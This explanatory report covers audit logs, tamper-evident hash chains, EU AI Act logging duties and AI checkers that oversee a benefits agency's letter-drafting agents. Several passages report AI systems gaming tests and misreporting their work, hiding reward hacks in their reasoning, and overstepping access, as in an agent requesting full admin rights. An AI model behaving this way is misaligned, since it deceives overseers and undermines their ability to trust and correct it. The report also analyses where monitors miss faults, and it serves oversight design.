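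The best place to keep an agent's log is usually the software around the model, which Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They explain that the harness turns the model's output into actions and passes the results back. It can therefore record each call even if the agent never mentions the call. But it may not record everything a call does. If the agent runs a script that changes 4,000 records, the harness may log a single command, so the agency also needs the database's own log.

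The trail also has to link these entries. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a "decision–action lineage", which links the source data to the decision, the action and then its effects, and adds an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. If the second agent belongs to another organisation, the agency's trail may stop at the handoff unless a contract gives the agency access to the rest.

### Tracing one sentence

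Suppose the cleaner meets someone with similar hours who receives the disability supplement, and the cleaner disputes her letter six months after it arrived. An investigator looks up the reference number and finds that the first draft and the posted letter are identical, so no official added the false sentence. An official had the draft on screen for 95 seconds and approved it without opening the cleaner's file.

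The instructions in force that day stated the sixteen-hour rule correctly. But the system had also read an old leaflet, which described the supplement as help for "people who cannot work". The agency has since removed the leaflet from its website, and the investigator can read it only because the trail includes a copy.

This doesn't prove that the leaflet caused the sentence, because a system can read a document without using it. The investigator could run the same model 20 times with the leaflet and 20 times without it, keeping all other inputs the same. If something like "no point in applying" appears in 15 of the first 20 letters and none of the others, the leaflet was almost certainly a cause. This test requires the original model, and AI companies withdraw old versions, sometimes within a year or two. The agency should run the test promptly or arrange to keep access to the model.

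The investigator then searches for every letter that had the leaflet among its sources and finds 900. Of these, 260 went to people working fewer than sixteen hours. The agency backdates the cleaner's claim and writes to the other 259 people. The record also shows that the team maintaining the sources had left the leaflet in the collection, and that the reviewing official's screen didn't display the leaflet.

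### Reviewability

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that explaining how a model reached its output isn't enough for accountability, because the causes and consequences of a decision extend well beyond the model. They say an organisation should make the whole process reviewable by keeping suitable records at each stage: commissioning the system, building the model, using it to make decisions and investigating the results.

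The approach comes from administrative law, under which courts review how officials made a decision. A judge doesn't need to scan an official's brain to ask whether the official considered the right facts and followed a fair procedure. Similarly, the investigator could find the leaflet without knowing how the model works internally.

Cobbe and colleagues wrote about automated decisions, but their approach suits open-ended output at least as well. The records would be just as useful if a court held that the cleaner's letter was only bad advice. The right records depend on who will review them and why, so the agency has to think about likely complaints before deciding what to log.

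### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act requires less than the table above. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't expressly require the log to identify a reviewer or show what the reviewer saw. A provider could still need to log some of these details to achieve the "traceability" the article calls for.

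Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. The retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. If the supplier hosts the logs, the agency should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

Six months is too short for the agency. If it deleted each letter's trail after six months and the cleaner complained a week later, the investigator would have only the letter. The word "appropriate" gives the agency good reason to keep the trail for as long as claimants can dispute what it told them. Like Article 14, these duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

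### Unfinished standards

Technical standards will fill in some of the detail. The European draft on logging is Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which went out for comment in May. It has separate clauses on events that reveal risks, events that suggest a substantial modification, and events that help deployers monitor a system. It also calls on organisations to keep reassessing which events they log. Like the Act, it places its clause on the people involved in review under remote biometric identification.

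The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a way to structure the logged information. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026 the international standard was at the final-draft stage, and neither standard was finished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European adoption of the international text.

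A separate draft covers human oversight. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and it isn't specific to any sector. It therefore seems unlikely to cover how an agency should review benefits letters.

Providers that follow a European standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, but only once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. The first AI Act standard cited there was EN 18286, on quality management, which the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the bodies that draft these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency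 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Detecting later changes

An audit trail is weak evidence if the people it might embarrass can quietly edit it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Each new fingerprint covers both the latest log entry and the fingerprint before it:

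fingerprint n = H(fingerprint n − 1, entry n)

Suppose someone changes entry 5,000 so that a 95-second review appears to have taken nine minutes. Fingerprint 5,000 would no longer match the entry, and recalculating it would change every later fingerprint. But someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all within seconds, and the new chain would look consistent.

The agency therefore needs to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside its control, such as its auditor, perhaps every evening. If anyone later changes an entry made before the fingerprint was sent, the chain will no longer match the auditor's copy. This method can't detect changes made before the fingerprint is sent.

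A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the reviewing screen recorded that an official "viewed the file" whenever the page loaded in the background, the chain would preserve that error. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. To check for letters missing from the log, the agency could compare the number logged with the number its mailroom posted. For an agent, the most important precaution is to give it no permission to write to its own log.

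### Storage, privacy and deletion

The hardest part of keeping a record is often preserving what the agent saw. Mitchell and colleagues note that the details of an agent's run are spread across components that can change or disappear. A web address in the log is of little use if the page has since changed, so the record needs a copy of the page or a reliable way to retrieve the old version. Storage is rarely the main obstacle for text, but screenshots and copies of large databases can take up a lot of space.

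Keeping copies conflicts with data protection. Six months of full records would contain about 1.2 million letters with extracts from claimants' files, including details of their disabilities. That is almost a second claimant database, and a thief might find it easier to search than the first. Stevens & Bolton report that the ICO wants organisations using agents to process only the information a task needs. The ICO also warns that complex systems may make it harder for people to exercise their information rights.

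The agency can reduce the conflict by logging a reference to the exact version of a claimant's file instead of a copy, provided the main system keeps old versions. It can also limit who may open the full record, log each time someone does, and give engineers a version without names. Deleting everything early would also protect privacy, but if the records contained evidence of the agency's mistakes, the agency would be the main beneficiary.

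Deleting an entry can break a hash chain. One solution is to build the chain from fingerprints of the entries and store the entries elsewhere. When the agency deletes an entry, its fingerprint remains and the chain can still be verified. The agency should add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number when it deletes the entry. Otherwise, someone could recover a short entry such as "12 hours" by trying likely values until one matched the fingerprint.

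### When the agent's account is wrong

An agent's summary can help an investigator find the relevant steps in a 200-step trajectory, but it isn't evidence of what happened. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes quick, tentative tests of a new Anthropic model on tasks that tempt AI systems to cheat. An automatic grader had marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice first suspected faults in the grader. Checking the code settled the question. The model had described its solution using slightly different numbers from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solution did.

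Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, and this reasoning can omit what drove the result. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested models on questions that contained hints about the answer. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are long out of date, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

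Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that penalised "reward hacks". These are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

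According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Treating the 26% as a rise in the number of shortcuts gives a rough idea of what an auditor would have seen. For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it mentioned about 89 and didn't mention 11. By the end it took 126, mentioning about 80 and leaving out 46. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have counted 10% fewer shortcuts, although the total had risen by a quarter and the number left out had quadrupled.

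In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout the run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

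Written reasoning is still worth keeping. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. An explicit mention gives an investigator a strong lead, but the lack of one proves very little. If an agent's reasoning doesn't mention treating two blank addresses as a match, the investigator still has to look at the records the agent merged.

### Searching thousands of transcripts

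Nobody can read all of these records, so researchers have built tools to search them by meaning. Docent, which the research organisation Transluce released in 2025, lets users ask questions in ordinary language, such as "where did the agent guess a missing value?" An AI model reads the transcripts and points to passages that seem to match. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used it for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran agents 21,730 times on standard tests. They found behaviour that the final scores alone would not have revealed. Some agents looked up the test online instead of solving the task, and others used the wrong credit card when booking flights.

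Finding such examples doesn't show how many others a tool missed. On TRAIL, the collection of labelled agent runs, the best model tested in 2025 scored only 11% at identifying both an error's type and its location. Newer models should do considerably better, and looking for one known problem is easier than finding every error. Inspect Scout, a newer open-source tool, lets users compare its results with human-assigned labels. The agency should make this comparison before relying on any search, preferably with some planted examples.

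Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). The detectors don't depend on the model's text disclosing the hacking, but they need access to the model's internal calculations, which customers using a model over the internet usually don't have.

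Even an accurate search can produce mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose the agency hadn't recorded which letters used the old leaflet and had to search all 1.2 million letters for wrong advice of this kind. If 200 contain it, a tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would return 180 correct results and about 6,000 false alarms. Checking the flagged letters at a minute each would take more than 100 hours. If the agency applied the same tool only to the 900 letters written with the leaflet, it would still find the 180, with three or four false alarms. Listing the sources in each letter's record would therefore help the search more than a somewhat better AI model would.

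### A log nobody reads

A log has some value before anyone opens it, because it preserves evidence for a later complaint, and staff may take more care when they know a record exists. But an unopened log can't stop an agent from emailing bank details to a stranger or show the agency that the cleaner has stopped thinking about the supplement. If nobody reads it within the retention period, the agency deletes the evidence without learning what it contained.

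The AI Act treats keeping logs and using them as separate duties. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs, while Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system and to inform the provider and the authorities if they identify certain risks or serious incidents. An agency that has a complete archive but assigns no one to examine it has met the retention duty at most.

Someone therefore needs working time to read the logs and the authority to pause the system or have its sources corrected. They can choose what to read partly by sampling, but they should also practise tracing. Once a month, an official could take a few posted letters and try to trace each statement about eligibility back to the rule and the claimant's file. If the official can't do so because the software saved a web address instead of the page, the agency can fix the problem before a claimant needs the answer.

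## How much of the checking can other AI systems do?

The benefits agency can't afford to have people read every letter and log, but it could afford an AI checker. This is a system that examines another system's outputs or actions and flags, blocks or passes them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) paid about nine cents a review for the most expensive of the three AI code reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* At that price, checking all 10,000 letters would cost under $900 a day, compared with the wages of about 240 people. The checker's value for money depends on how many faults it finds and how many sound letters it stops.

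### How a checker reaches a verdict

The simplest checker is a language model that receives an item and a list of written rules. The agency could give it the questions from its written standard, such as whether the rules, as they apply to the claimant, support every statement about what she can get. Anthropic's checker for its coding agent has more than twenty default rules against actions such as mass deletion, disabling logs and running code from untrusted sources. Under its instructions, it must also judge an action by its effects rather than its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the checker has to evaluate what the script does.

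A checker can also compare a text with its sources. For the letter, it splits the text into claims, looks up each one in the claimant's file and the benefit rules, and marks it as supported, contradicted or not found in them. Given the current rules, it could find that "no point in applying" contradicts the sixteen-hour limit, but given the old leaflet, which describes the supplement as help for "people who cannot work", it might mark the same sentence as supported.

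An AI critic comments on a draft, much as an editor would. It can raise problems that no rule covers, but someone has to decide which comments are right. A model is less reliable when it criticises and corrects its own draft. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research in which self-correction without outside feedback did not reliably improve a model's reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

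The checker has to judge an agent's action before it runs, and that action is often one line of a long task. In an example from inside Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The checker caught the mismatch.

Better instructions can greatly increase the number of errors that the same tool finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine learning papers. When Claude Code reviewed the papers freely, it found 29% of the astrophysics errors and 34% of the machine learning errors. With structured instructions, it found 61% and 73%. In astrophysics, its catch rate for wrong numbers rose from 42% to 91%, but its rate for faulty citations reached only 27%. The agency should therefore try better instructions before it pays for a better model.

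It should also be careful about the error rate it tells the checker to expect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked figures that another AI system had taken from company accounts. Over 540 sessions, the reviewer looked up more of the figures when its instructions stated a higher error rate. This was partly sensible, because the instructions also put a cost on each look-up. But a checker told that only one letter in 400 is faulty may look up less, much as people check less when errors are rare.

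### Catch rates and false alarms for code

Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a comparison with the official fix. The reviewers could read the whole project and write tests of their own. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering.

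The models reviewed better at higher effort. Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, the lowest rate for any model at any setting. Across all the reviews, the models rejected 205 of 495 wrong changes (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%).

Reviewers with those rates would make a mediocre filter. Shen and colleagues found that about one in six Django changes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. Out of 1,000 such changes, reviewers at those rates would reject about 69 of the 167 wrong ones and 71 of the 833 correct ones, so about half of the rejections would be mistakes. The share of wrong changes among those accepted would fall from 16.7% to 11.4%.

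The reviewers may have done somewhat better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required the behaviour that the strict test checks, so accepting them may not have been an error. The changes were also unusually hard to fault because they had all already passed a set of tests.

### Catch rates and false alarms for actions

Anthropic's action checker runs a quick filter on every action, then a slower check on those the filter flags. Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company.

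| | Harmless real actions blocked | Unauthorised real actions missed | Synthetic attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If the agency's agent took 10,000 harmless actions a day, the filter alone would stop 850 of them and the two stages together about 40. An agency that feared missed faults more than delay could have officials review everything the filter flags, though with 850 false alarms a day they would probably soon tire.

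The 17% is the most relevant miss rate, but it comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes unauthorised actions that nobody noticed, which a checker may well miss more often. Outside testing has since helped Anthropic improve the checker, whose miss rate on synthetic cases fell from 12% to 7%.

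### Auto mode in real use

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7 on the ten-point severity scale. Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that scored 7 or higher and that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The share under auto mode was 2.4%, and manual approval did worse at every severity level tested.

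At the time, users or their employers chose whether to use auto mode, so the comparison was not randomised. People who handle live databases may have kept manual approval because their work is risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which companies with sensitive systems may be less likely to do.

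The pre-selection is a bigger problem, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 400 of the auto mode ones. About 6 manual sessions and 10 auto mode sessions would then contain serious harm, making auto mode more dangerous. With different numbers of flagged sessions, manual mode could just as easily be the more dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so nobody outside the company can work out which is the case.

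Using a model as the grader may favour the checker too. If the two have similar weaknesses, the grader tends to miss the same kind of harm that the checker misses. Under manual approval, people also let through plenty of harm that a model easily recognises, which the grader counts.

Anthropic could settle the matter by randomly assigning willing users to one mode or the other and having people grade a random sample of all their sessions without knowing the mode. The existing comparison points the same way as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, so the checker is likely better than ordinary clicking, though nobody can yet say by how much in real use.

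### When checkers miss the same faults

An obvious way to improve on one checker is to add another. Suppose each misses 10% of faulty letters. If their misses are independent, both miss a given faulty letter with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same letters, the second adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%. With m for each checker's miss rate and r for the correlation between their misses, the general formula is

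share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Even a modest correlation between the two checkers' misses removes much of the benefit of a second checker. At r = 0.3, both checkers miss 3.7% of faulty letters. If the agency sends 500 faulty letters a month, about 18 would get past both, compared with 5 if their misses were independent and 50 if they always missed the same letters.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, while all the systems combined found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. That would be surprising if the type of error had no effect on what the systems missed. It suggests that AI checkers could easily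 miss the problem in the version of the cleaner's letter that leaves out the sixteen-hour rule.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also add up when an organisation combines checkers. If five checkers each wrongly flag 5% of sound letters, and their errors are independent, about 23% of sound letters will get at least one flag. The agency would have to recheck nearly 2,300 letters a day.

Using a second checker from a different company may make the two checkers' errors less correlated, but it won't help if both read the same old leaflet. A different method is more likely to help. A few lines of ordinary software can compare the claimant's hours with sixteen, and checking against a list of required facts can reveal an omission that a general request to "find problems" would miss. Adding a person doesn't guarantee independence either, since Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same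 commands as its checker.

The agency can plant faults in the work to measure how often two checkers miss the same ones, as it would for a second human reader. If each checker misses 5 of 50 planted faults and four of those are the same, the second checker catches only one fault that the first missed, and the agency should spend the money for it on something else.

### People working with an AI critic

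An AI critic could also help an official who still makes the final judgement. There is little direct evidence on how well this works. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues, in which AI critics caught more bugs in AI-written code than unaided people did. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critique to the human one in 63% of cases. The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, but a person working with a critic made this mistake less often than the critic alone.

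The models in that study are now very old, and today's critics should find more. The improvement in false alarms seems likely to last, because a person can often dismiss an invented bug by looking at the line. A critic's effect on the person's own catch rate is harder to predict. Suppose a critic flags 70 of 100 faulty letters. An official agrees with 56 of those flags, then skims the unflagged letters and finds 3 of the 30 faulty ones the critic missed. Together they stop 59 faulty letters, fewer than the critic would have stopped alone. An official who kept reading the unflagged letters carefully might bring the total well above 70.

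People and AI reviewers seem to notice different things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several credited the AI reviewers with reading a paper's code and finding that it didn't match the text. One thought the human reviewers were very good and the AI had surpassed them only in checking the code. This suggests that the critic should make the tedious comparisons and the official should handle questions that depend on knowing claimants, such as how a woman with twelve hours' work will read a discouraging sentence.

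The agency could test this arrangement by planting faults in letters and showing officials the critic's comments on a random half of the letters. It should report results separately for the faults the critic missed, because relying on the critic would do damage in those cases.

### METR's review of Anthropic

AI companies also use AI checkers on their own models, where a missed problem could do far more harm than a misleading letter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report argues both that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company would probably prevent a misaligned model from doing catastrophic damage. Its safeguards include automated monitoring of records after the event, checkers that block actions, and reviews of code changes. Anthropic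 considers it only "somewhat likely" that these safeguards would prevent catastrophe in the worst case, where a model is broadly misaligned and nobody knows.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agree that the risk was low as of July. They attribute this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or to how Anthropic trained them. They think the report falls far short of ruling out misalignment with any confidence, and they doubt that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic removed from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

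*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. That is a fair summary, but agreement that the risk is low gives little support for relying on AI checkers. If the risk was low because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage, that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, and safety then depends more on the monitoring.

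METR didn't test the monitoring itself. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change. The public therefore has a critical opinion from reviewers with more access, but no independent measurement of how often the monitoring catches problems.

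### Is this still human oversight?

Suppose the agency has an AI checker read every letter, sends the 9,700 that pass, and gives the other 300 to officials. Supporters would call this human oversight because people decide which harms matter, write the rules, plant faults to test the checker, judge the 300 letters, and can change the system or switch it off. This resembles the human-in-command arrangement in the European Commission's 2019 guidelines. Article 14 of the AI Act also doesn't generally require anyone to read an output before it takes effect.

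Critics would answer that each of these jobs can become a formality. An AI system can draft the rules, write the planted faults, score the results and summarise the 300 letters, leaving an official to approve the summary. Anthropic's report on its own models includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. This review may be useful, but it can't replace a person who understands the argument. An official who can't tell when the checker is wrong mostly serves to take the blame, as Ben Green warned.

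The law already settles the question in some cases. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a person who designs or tests a system isn't meaningfully involved in its individual decisions, so a benefit decision would still be solely automated if an AI checker were added. The Commission likewise doesn't count automated checks as editorial control. The question is more open for ordinary letters, code and agents' actions.

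Besides an organisation chart, supporters need to show a recent catch rate for each serious kind of fault, including omissions, measured with faults that people chose. They should also be able to point to referred letters on which officials correctly overruled the checker, and to occasions when someone changed a rule or paused the system because of a bad result. It also matters who does the overseeing. A Claude Code user who never opens the settings still has human oversight of a sort, but the people who set most of the limits and test the checker work for Anthropic.

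Critics of human review need to show that the reviewers make no difference, for example because officials approve bad referrals planted as tests or because nobody acts when reviewers catch fewer errors. They also need to offer a realistic alternative. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so replacing those permission prompts with an automated checker removed little human oversight. Replacing an official who opens the file and checks the claimant's hours would remove much more.

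The agency could test part of the dispute. Someone outside the team could secretly delete the checker's eligibility rule in a copy of the system that sends no real letters, then record how long the team takes to notice. If the team is still reporting no problems after a month, nobody is effectively overseeing the checker.
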